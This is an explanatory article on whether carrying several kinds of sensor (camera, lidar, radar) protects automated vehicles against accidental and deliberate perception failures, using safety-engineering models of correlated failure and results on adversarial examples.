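# Sensor diversity, independent failures and the cost of attacking machine perception

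## Why vehicles carry several kinds of sensor, and what an attacker changes

Most automated vehicles carry several kinds of sensor. Cameras record images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves. Satellite receivers and motion sensors track where the vehicle is. Software combines these outputs into one estimate of what is around the vehicle, a step called sensor fusion. Waymo (2024), an American robotaxi company, announced a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, whose fields of view overlap all around the car.

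Vehicles carry several kinds of sensor partly because no single sensor measures everything that driving requires. The mixture is also a safety measure, since every sensor sometimes misses an obstacle and a sensor of another kind may detect it. A car with one camera, one lidar and one radar has three chances to detect a van that has broken down in its lane. If an attacker wants the car to miss the van and has had time to prepare, does the car still have three chances, or closer to one?

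### What each sensor measures, and what defeats it

A camera records the light from a scene as a flat image. A neural network, a program that has learned from many examples, turns the image into a list of detections, each with a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Of the three sensors, only the camera registers colour, so the car depends on it for traffic lights. The camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from the image. Darkness, direct sun, rain and fog all spoil the image.

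Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, relies on cameras alone; the company began to phase out radar in mid-2021. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the software, and its summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the software failed to recognise conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In some, it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The conditions at issue were glare, fog and airborne dust, which the regulator calls relatively common, and nobody had attacked the cars. The investigation was still open in July, when the regulator sent Tesla NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), requesting all material connected with an internal Tesla document titled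 "Radar Saves Us". Nine crashes among some 2.4 million vehicles cannot show how many radar would have prevented, and neither NHTSA document compares these cars with similar ones that had radar.

Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. If an echo returns after 200 billionths of a second, the light has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the surface it hit is 30 metres away. Many such measurements make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of dots that traces the shapes around the car. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Rain and fog hinder it by scattering and weakening the pulses, as *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) notes. *AD²* (2026) says that lidar also detects dark and mirror-like objects poorly, and that its scan has gaps between layers of measurements.

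Automotive radar sends out a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency changes steadily. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 papers on attacks against vehicle perception, describes how the radar multiplies the returning echo with the outgoing signal. The further away the object, the later the echo and the wider the gap between the two frequencies, so the gap gives the distance. The Doppler effect, the shift in frequency that motion produces, gives the speed. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but according to *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025), it yields fewer points than lidar and captures an object's outline poorly. Metal strengthens the echo, while wood is virtually transparent to radar, as *AD²* points out. Guard rails and drain covers can therefore return strong echoes unrelated to traffic, known as clutter, which can hide a real obstacle.

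Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, a review of fusion methods, grade the three sensors like this:

| Performance in | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Poor | Medium | High |
| Fog | Poor | Poor | High |
| Night | Medium | High | High |

These are reviewers' grades rather than measurements, but the row for fog shows the problem with counting sensors. Cameras and lidar both use light, and fog weakens both, so a car with three kinds of sensor may have only one that works well in fog.

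Satellite positioning and inertial sensors locate the vehicle, while cameras, lidar and radar perceive its surroundings. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use the same division in *SoK*, a second review of sensor attacks. A satellite receiver works out an absolute position from the arrival times of several satellites' signals, and loses it in a tunnel or among tall buildings. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation. When the satellite signal drops out, software can carry on from the last known position by adding up the motion since then, which navigators call dead reckoning, but the errors add up as well. If the unit overstates acceleration by a constant 0.05 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by ½ × 0.05 × t² metres after t seconds, or 10 metres after 20 seconds. The two work well together because the inertial unit needs no signal from outside and satellite positioning,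 though it can fail abruptly, does not drift in this way.

### How software combines the sensors

Fusion systems differ in how much they process each sensor's data before merging it. Wei and colleagues write D₁ to Dₙ for the raw data from n sensors, E for extracting features, H for turning features into detections, G for merging, and Z for the final result.

One method combines finished detections, and engineers call it late fusion:

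Z = G(H(E(D₁)), …, H(E(Dₙ)))

Each sensor has its own complete chain of software. Suppose the lidar software reports a three-dimensional box around what seems to be a van. The system uses calibration data to project that box onto the camera image. If the projected box overlaps a box from the camera software by more than a set threshold, the system treats the two as one object. Overlap is usually measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Designers can choose how early to discard weak detections. *CLOCs* (2020), a camera-and-lidar system of this type, keeps all the candidates that detectors normally discard, to lose as few correct ones as possible before the comparison.

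A system can also combine learned features:

Z = H(G(E(D₁), …, E(Dₙ)))

In this approach, a neural network converts each sensor's data into features, which are numbers that encode patterns useful for recognising objects. The system then merges the features, often on a map of the scene from above, and looks for objects in the result. Wei and colleagues describe this as the most widely used approach. The network can learn combinations that neither sensor's data would reveal alone, but the system has no separate camera and lidar detections to compare. Tight coupling has a drawback even without an attacker. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) describes one tightly coupled design as vulnerable when bad weather or surface damage degrades a sensor, or when a sensor fails.

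The remaining method uses one sensor's output to direct the search in another's data. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this cascade fusion. In Frustum PointNet (2018), the software first finds an object in the camera image and draws a box around it. It then extends the box outward into the scene and examines the lidar points inside that volume. Where it finds no object in the image, it does not search the lidar points. RRPN (2019) uses radar data to choose which regions of the camera image the detector examines. However, Wei and colleagues class both systems as early fusion, the merging of raw data, and *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion for Auto Driving Perception* (2022) notes that several newer methods do not fit easily into any of the traditional categories.

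### Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Diversity is redundancy with components of different kinds, so that a single cause is less likely to defeat them all. Two identical cameras side by side are redundant because one still works if a stone cracks the other's lens, but low sun blinds both. If a radar replaces one of the cameras, the pair still has a working sensor in low sun.

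Makers use "redundancy" and "diversity" more loosely. Waymo (2026) writes that lidar and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited, though the stricter term is diversity. In an earlier guide to its perception system, Waymo (2021) wrote that "sensor diversity" makes fusion possible and so raises confidence in what the system detects.

Whether a car's different sensors can back each other up depends on the task. Cameras, lidar and radar can all detect a broken-down van, but only cameras can detect that a traffic light is red. If glare hides the light from every camera, the lidar and radar cannot supply the missing colour information.

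### When somebody wants the failure

Glare and fog occur by chance, whatever sensors a car carries, and a safety engineer mainly needs to know how often they occur. An attacker, however, chooses the place, the moment and the object, so a condition that almost never occurs by chance can matter a great deal if someone can produce it at will.

Attackers differ in whether they take the defense into account. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning model misread them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls an attacker who is unaware of the defense "oblivious", and treats tests against such an attacker as only a sanity check. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and acts accordingly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a stricter definition for testing. The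 designers first specify their defense completely. The attacker then uses knowledge of that defense to build an attack, limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker can know and do. If the designers change the defense, the attacker may adapt again.

The same paper recommends scoring a defense against the best attack for each input. Suppose, for example, that two attacks each fool a detector on half of the images, and the halves do not overlap. The detector is right on half of the images against either attack alone, but an attacker who chooses between the two for each image can fool it on all of them.

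How well an attacker can adapt depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the layout of a neural network but not the numerical values it has learned. For a vehicle, full knowledge would include the fusion software, including how much weight it gives each sensor and how much disagreement it tolerates. A black-box attacker might have to hire the same model of car and watch how it reacts.

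Security researchers assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the system, following a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning, but lets a defense keep some limited information secret if the designers can justify it, such as random numbers that the system draws afresh each time. NIST says the purpose of white-box tests is to find out how a system holds up in the worst case, and it regards black-box attacks as the most practical. A successful white-box attack therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not whether a stranger at the roadside could find and use it.

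Attackers also have different goals. A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there, such as the van in the lane, which can lead to a collision. A phantom attack makes the system perceive an object that is not there, which can cause hard braking on an empty road. Khan and colleagues, who call phantom attacks "appearance attacks", define both types in terms of traffic signs but also apply the terms to attacks on the detection of other objects.

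Zhang and colleagues stress that a false sensor reading does harm only if it survives fusion and then the software that tracks objects, predicts their movements and plans the car's path. Those later stages can filter out the error or amplify it.

### Two claims about sensor diversity

The belief that several kinds of sensor protect a car from attack draws on two claims. One is that different sensors fail independently, so the chance that they all miss an obstacle is the product of their separate chances of missing it. Some designers explicitly aim for this independence. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* describes "True Redundancy", a concept that is supposed to ensure that sensors are independent, as a promising direction for reliable fusion.

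The other, more modest claim is that fusion raises attack cost even when sensor failures are not independent. Attack cost means the time, skill, knowledge, equipment, access and risk of being caught that an attack involves. The reasoning is that an attacker who has to deal with a camera and a radar together has more to do than one who faces a camera alone.

Khan and colleagues found that papers demonstrating an attack on a single sensor often recommend sensor fusion as the remedy, without evidence that the fusion software would stop that attack. Only 7 of the 48 papers in their review investigate attacks on fused systems. They say it is false to assume that redundancy alone makes fusion secure, and they argue that the fusion software gives an attacker a new target. We can't tell from their criticism whether adding sensors makes an attack more expensive, or by how much.

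## How safety engineering turns independence into a number

Suppose a car brakes when either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. Engineers use the word "channel" for a chain of equipment and software that can do the job alone. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both miss the same obstacle is the product of the separate chances:

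P(both fail) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

If two channels each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Redundancy is appealing in large part because this product rule lets engineers build an excellent system from two mediocre channels. Making a single channel a thousand times more reliable could take years, if it is possible at all.

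The rule holds only if the channels fail independently, meaning that a failure in one carries no information about whether the other will fail. After the camera has missed the van, the radar must still have a 999 in 1,000 chance of detecting it. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use the same figures and write that claims of independent failure are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct".

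### When one cause reaches every channel

Aeroperú Flight 603, a Boeing 757, took off from Lima at night in October 1996 with tape over static ports, small holes in the fuselage through which an aircraft senses the outside air pressure. Ground staff had put the tape on before washing the aircraft and had forgotten to remove it. The captain and first officer each had a set of instruments, and a third set was in reserve. All three depended on air pressure, so the crew could trust none of them for height or speed. They asked the controller for their altitude, and he told them 9,700 feet. But his screen showed the altitude the aircraft was transmitting, which came from the same faulty pressure readings. The aircraft was actually close to the sea. It struck the water, and all 70 people on board died.

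The tape caused errors in four of the crew's five altitude readings. It could not affect the fifth, from the radio altimeter, which measures height by timing radio waves that bounce off the surface. The radio altimeter set off correct warnings that the aircraft was too low, but the other four readings contradicted it, and the crew had by then heard so many conflicting alarms that they did not know which to believe.

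A simple way to put such causes into the arithmetic is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming devised for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels at once, and that the rest are independent. For two channels that each fail with probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, meaning that one failure in 20 has a shared cause, the first term is about 0.0000009 and the second is 0.00005. Their sum is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times higher than the product rule predicts. The second channel therefore reduces failures by a factor of about 20, or 1/β, rather than the 1,000 the designer hoped for.

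A third channel hardly helps. It shrinks the first term to less than one in a billion but leaves the second unchanged, because in this model a shared cause disables every channel. Making each channel ten times more reliable while β stays the same improves the pair only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent. With the original channels, the designer would have to reduce β to about 0.001, the failure rate of a single channel, to get the pair close to one failure in a million.

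Engineers seldom have records of enough joint failures to measure β, so they usually estimate it by judgement. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for this. Engineers score a design on features such as physical separation and the use of different technologies, then convert the score into a value of β. A value obtained this way, such as 5%, still rests on judgement, though the checklist makes that judgement more orderly.

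### Why hard cases make channels fail together

The beta factor is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, and it suits specific causes, such as a strip of tape. But two channels can also fail together when they share no parts and nothing is broken, because both operate in the same situations and some of those are hard for both.

Littlewood and Strigini show this with two programs that watch a computer network for intruders. The same reasoning works for two sensors on a car. Let x be a driving situation and P(x) the share of situations that are of this kind. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that channel A misses an obstacle in situation x, and θ_B(x) the chance that channel B does. Averaging over all situations gives each channel's overall miss rate:

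Q_A = Σ P(x) θ_A(x)  and  Q_B = Σ P(x) θ_B(x)

Now make a generous assumption: within any one situation, the two channels fail independently. In situation x both miss with probability θ_A(x) θ_B(x), so over all driving

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)

This is the average of a product. The covariance of two quantities is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Therefore

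P(both fail) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The product rule includes only the first term, so its answer is correct when the covariance is zero and too small when the same situations tend to be hard for both channels.

An invented example shows how large the second term can be. Suppose one situation in 100 is foggy, and a camera and a lidar each miss a tenth of obstacles in fog and none in clear air. Each has an overall miss rate of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, as before. But they both miss with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of their miss rates. Now suppose a radar replaces the lidar. It misses nothing in fog but misses a tenth of obstacles amid metal clutter, which also occurs in one situation in 100 and never in fog. The radar's miss rate is again 0.001, but the camera and radar never fail together. The covariance is now slightly negative, so the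 pair does better than independent channels would.

A buyer who compares only overall miss rates cannot tell the lidar from the radar. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each channel's miss rate by category of case. They also give a cautious upper limit on how often both channels miss, for use when nobody knows how failures correlate within a category. The limit is the better channel's miss rate in each category, multiplied by how often that category occurs and summed over all categories. In the example, it is 1 in 1,000 for the camera and lidar, which is no improvement on either alone, and zero for the camera and radar. All these calculations depend on P(x), the mix of situations on the road, but an attacker can choose the situation.

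The idea that difficulty varies from case to case entered the theory through Eckhardt and Lee, who in 1985 modelled two teams writing a program to the same specification. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, explain the reasoning. If one program fails on an input, the input was probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it as well. Their illustration is flight-control software, for which landing in severe wind shear is harder than level flight in calm air. In the model the two teams come from the same pool of programmers and find the same inputs hard, so θ_A and θ_B are the same function θ, and the covariance turns into a variance:

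P(both fail) = Q² + var(θ)

If some inputs are harder than others, the variance in difficulty is positive, so programs written by two teams will have correlated failures even if the teams never communicate.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that have to work differently, for example with different algorithms. Each team then has its own function θ. If the inputs that are hard for one team are easier for the other, the covariance shrinks and can fall below zero. This is the theoretical case for diversity, such as pairing a camera with a radar, over mere separation. The theory does not give the size of the benefit, which has to be measured by counting failures.

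### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known count of shared failures comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested a method in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer is used. The method's advocates had assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions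 on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output values differed from a reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the expected number of cases with at least two failures would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), which reworks the data. The failure counts in the original paper support this figure. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

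Some of the shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings of geometry. The program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is zero if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding code differed, but the first version failed every time the second did. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

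The programmers were students, most with less than a year of professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. But they also point out that their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

The programs in the experiment did not fail independently, but combining them still improved reliability. The Centre for Software Reliability's *Diversity*, an overview of research at City University in London, reports that three-version systems built from these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Based on Knight and Leveson's failure counts, independent failures would have made the average three-version system more than 600 times as reliable as a single version.

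Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and trios that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. With independent failures, the trios would have averaged less than one. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed, but a buyer would have no way of knowing in advance which ones.

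### Where carmakers claim the credit

A camera and a radar have less in common than two programs written to one specification, and vehicle safety engineers give credit for that difference. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, assigns each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The level depends on how badly people could get hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver could still control the car. A higher level requires more rigorous and expensive development.

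The standard allows designers to split a requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower grade, a step called ASIL decomposition. A requirement at ASIL D can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A. In each permitted split, the grades of the two parts add up to the original if A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Decomposition resembles the product rule in that two weaker channels can replace one stronger one, although the grades are not probabilities.

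Here too, the two elements must be sufficiently independent, and the designers have to support that claim with an analysis of dependent failures. They look for common causes, such as a shared power supply, clock or software library, and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one element brings down the other. The analysis is mainly qualitative, and designers don't have to estimate a β or a covariance. Decomposition leaves the standard's numerical targets for random hardware faults unchanged, so it relaxes the requirements that address design mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that failures from such mistakes were correlated.

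Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, applies the argument to hours of validation data. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, with the two systems combined in the finished product. Each channel builds its own full model of the surroundings. Elsewhere Mobileye states the product rule: the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. By the company's figures, a system that fuses its sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data for each software update, while separate channels need only tens of thousands. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* gives the larger figure as only "millions", so the claimed saving differs considerably between the company's pages.

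Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, shows where such figures come from. Weast worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company. His target is at most one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours of driving. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and each hour counts as one trial, independent channels fail together once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, hours. By a standard rule of statistics, showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in N hours takes about 3N hours without a single occurrence. That makes 30,000 hours for one of Weast's channels and 300 million hours for a fused system that has to match the pair, which agrees well with Mobileye's "tens of thousands" and "hundreds of millions". (Weast's further claim, that the result is 10,000 times safer than a human driver, does not follow. He credits humans with one injury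 crash in 50,000 hours, so the ratio is 2,000.)

The design has a substantial advantage that does not depend on multiplying failure probabilities. Weast argues that if mud covers the front camera or a metal plate in the road interferes with the radar, a car with two complete channels can keep driving on the unaffected one.

The saving in test hours depends on the channels failing independently. Mobileye's figure is 30,000 hours for each channel and about a billion for the pair, according to an article on the news site MacSurfer. The article's objection is that a situation that fools the cameras may also fool the radar and lidar. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The answer is reassuring if the only danger is a software bug, but less reassuring if one event, such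 as falling into water, can damage both phones.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the argument more formally. It estimates that direct validation would take more than a billion hours, and it requires only that the subsystems be approximately independent. The important question is therefore how close to independent they must be.

### What is known about perception

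Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, take up that question. They measure dependence with the correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for channels that always fail together. For two channels with the same small failure probability p, the covariance identity becomes

P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρp

The formula closely resembles the beta-factor model, with ρ in place of β. If p is much smaller than ρ, the first term hardly matters, and a second channel reduces failures by a factor of about 1/ρ, however good the channels are.

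With Weast's figures in the formula (p at 1 in 10,000 and ρ at 0.01), the two channels fail together about once in a million hours. Most people would call that correlation negligible, but it makes the result a hundred times worse than the product rule gives and misses his target of once in 10 million hours. To meet the target, ρ would have to stay below about 0.0009. Gottschalk and colleagues make a similar calculation for test data. In their most favourable case, directly proving that a perception system beats human drivers takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion.

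Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing by measurement that the correlation is small enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The correlation shows up in joint failures, the rare events that made direct testing impractical. For Weast's pair, measuring it would again take hundreds of millions of hours. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, came to a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very high reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

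The alternative is to argue from physics. Sunlight that dazzles a camera does not affect a radar, and establishing this does not require a million hours of driving. The argument is strong for the sensor itself, but a channel also includes the software that interprets the sensor's data, usually a neural network, and the evidence about that software is less reassuring.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects and recorded when both got the same image wrong. With the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Using different architectures barely changed the correlation, but using separate training data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66. Training the networks specifically to avoid each other's mistakes could push it below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%. The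 most encouraging result came from giving the networks different inputs. When each viewed three-dimensional digits from its own angle, the average correlation was only about 0.25.

Even 0.25 would limit the benefit of a second channel to a factor of about four. But that number should not be applied to a car, because it comes from small networks that were tested on toy images and made mistakes far more often than a road vehicle could be allowed to. Five views of a digit also differ much less than a photograph and a radar echo do, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the findings do not directly apply to camera, lidar and radar. The experiments do support varying the input and the training data in preference to the design of the network. They also make it hard to justify assuming independence until someone disproves it.

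*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, is the most detailed guide to accidental common causes in real sensors. Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin, and judge that independence holds reasonably well for isolated environmental conditions, such as direct sun on a camera. Fog is a harder case because, in Mobileye's arrangement, it would impair the whole camera channel and also the lidar, which is half of the other channel.

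Possenti and colleagues find independence least credible for calibration faults, software faults and combinations of faults. Calibration records each sensor's position and direction. If vibration or a knock turns a lidar by one degree, a car 50 metres ahead appears almost a metre to one side. The lidar still passes its self-tests, but its measurements no longer line up with the camera's. Software faults inside the sensors can cause a similar error by delaying measurements. At 30 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second puts a stationary obstacle three metres from its true position. In both cases each sensor appears to work normally, and the error appears when the system combines their measurements.

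Complete and separate channels protect against some shared failures, since neither needs the other's data to build its picture of the surroundings. They may still depend on the same clock, power supply or estimate of the car's position, and they need a shared component to choose between them when they disagree. A fault in any of these could affect both channels at once.

The combined faults are the most speculative part of the taxonomy. In one, a cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light. In another, a worn lidar scanner operates in fog, and its shifting blind spots are hard to tell from ordinary variation in the scene. Possenti and colleagues arrived at these by combining single faults on paper, and they have no figures for how often they happen. They don't measure correlation for the other categories either, so their ranking is an informed judgement about where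 to look.

The safety standards divide the causes of sensor failure awkwardly. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, while fog falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the equipment is not good enough for the conditions. A team could complete its ISO 26262 analysis of dependent failures, find no part shared by the camera and lidar, and still have two channels that fail in the same fog. A cracked lens falls under both standards because it is a hardware fault that becomes dangerous in damp weather.

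## Why independence under accident says little about attack

Suppose a car's camera and radar fail independently across a million equally likely driving conditions, each described in enough detail to determine whether each sensor detects an obstacle. Each sensor fails in 1,000 conditions, or 0.1%. By the product rule, both fail in just one condition.

A car that encounters one of these conditions in each hour of driving will encounter the one that makes both sensors fail about once in a million hours. An attacker who knows which condition it is and can produce it makes both sensors fail on every attempt, so the claim of independence, though true, gives the car no protection against this attacker.

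### From an average to a worst case

Independence is a fact about how often conditions arise. Let f(x) be the chance that both sensors fail in condition x, and let P(x) again be the share of driving that takes place in x. When failures come about by accident,

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) f(x)

An attacker does not draw conditions from P(x). If R is the set of conditions that the attacker can bring about, the relevant figure is

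max f(x), for x in R

In the example, the average is 0.000001. The maximum is 1 if the attacker can produce the shared condition and 0 if not. The second formula does not include P(x), so data on how often the sensors fail in ordinary driving cannot determine the maximum.

Chance still matters when a condition makes failure more likely but not certain. Suppose that in the worst condition the attacker can produce, each of two sensors independently misses a tenth of obstacles. Both then miss, and the attack succeeds, in 1% of attempts. This protects a particular car fairly well against an attacker who gets one try, but an attacker who can try 100 passing cars has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

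The figures that carmakers and suppliers quote, including Weast's, are averages over ordinary driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes radar and cameras as having "completely non-correlated errors", on the grounds that bad weather affects cameras and stray metal objects affect radar. On most roads, fog and stray metal arise for unrelated reasons, but an attacker can deliberately combine them by dumping scrap metal on a road on a foggy night.

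### Whether an attacker can reach the shared failures

Security against an attacker depends on whether the joint failure set is empty and, if it isn't, whether the attacker can reach it and how much effort that takes. Independence guarantees that the set is not empty, because if two sensors each fail sometimes and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is the product of the two chances, which is above zero. Littlewood and Strigini write that independence is "clearly not the optimum result". The best possible result is that each sensor works wherever the other fails.

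A pair of sensors with correlated failures can be harder to attack than an independent pair. If a camera and a lidar fail together only in thick fog, they will have more accidents than the independent pair, but few attackers can create fog on a motorway. An attacker can still wait for it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, and a larger share of their attacks succeeds. Attackers can therefore exploit conditions they can predict as well as those they can create.

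It is tempting to assume that a one-in-a-million condition must be very unlike normal ones, and so hard to bring about. For image classifiers this is wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random noise to images, shifting every pixel value by an amount with standard deviation σ. They then applied a classical theorem of geometry. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy images wrong, at least half of the noisy images lie within this distance of an error:

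−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of one in a million, the distance is 4.75σ. The noise typically moves an image by σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values, so a small colour image with 3,072 values moves by about 55σ. An error that random noise causes once in a million tries can therefore be less than a tenth as far away as the noise usually moves the image.

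The theorem holds for any set of errors, including those that two sensors share, as long as the noise acts on the data from both. For one sensor that fails one time in a thousand, the guaranteed distance is 3.09σ. Adding a second, independent sensor makes failure a thousand times rarer but increases that distance by only about 50%, to 4.75σ.

A deliberate search can find a rare mistake much closer to the original image than random changes do. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, random changes with a typical size of 31.4 made a network mistake a photograph for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. A search that used the network's own calculations to steer the changes found the same mistake at a distance of 0.189, more than 160 times closer. These distances are measured in pixel values, which nobody at the roadside can set one by one, and real driving conditions do not follow a normal curve.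 The result therefore shows that a failure's rarity is poor evidence of its distance, but not that anyone could trigger the failures a car's sensors share.

Other theorems go further, implying that any classifier with enough inputs must have errors close to almost every image. They assume that each class of image spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption using the same pictures at several resolutions. The share of the space that real classes occupy shrank exponentially as resolution rose, so the theorems do not apply to them, and a robust classifier may be possible in principle. Attacks nevertheless needed less distortion at higher resolutions, and forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than forcing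 any wrong label. Why this happens is still unknown.

### Three kinds of diversity

Designers can try to shrink the joint failure set in several ways, and Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three by what the designers aim for.

Designers who use separation isolate the channels from as many common causes as they can, for example by using separate power supplies or programming teams that never meet. The best result they can expect is independent failures, and they will usually fall short of it, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

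Forced diversity means making the channels work differently, for instance by requiring different algorithms, so that unavoidable influences affect each channel differently. Failures can then be negatively correlated, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, but designers have no clear guide to how much they will gain.

Tailored diversity requires more knowledge, because designers choose each channel to be strong against what tends to defeat the other. Littlewood and Strigini's example is a pair of hardware units that are most reliable in different temperature ranges. They also apply the idea to defense in depth, where each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

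Of the three, tailored diversity is the most direct way to seek an empty joint failure set, but it covers only the threats that the designers had in mind. A camera and a radar complement each other well in darkness and fog. To claim that they also do so under attack, designers would have to compare how the two sensors fail under a list of attacks, as they did for darkness and fog. Littlewood and Strigini found little tailored diversity in computer security, where most proposals relied on separation or forced diversity in the hope that the same attack would not defeat every version.

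### Thirteen servers

Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's root name servers to show how much depends on the attack. These servers are at the top of the directory that converts names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses. There are 13 of them, far apart, and the service is meant to survive as long as one keeps working. Fires, floods and hardware faults at distant sites are close to independent, so the chance of losing all 13 to such accidents is negligible.

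An attacker who wants to wreck all 13 buildings needs close to 13 times the effort of wrecking one. The distance between sites may raise that further, since an enemy with few people is unlikely to reach two sites at once. Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server also takes 13 times the effort of guessing one.

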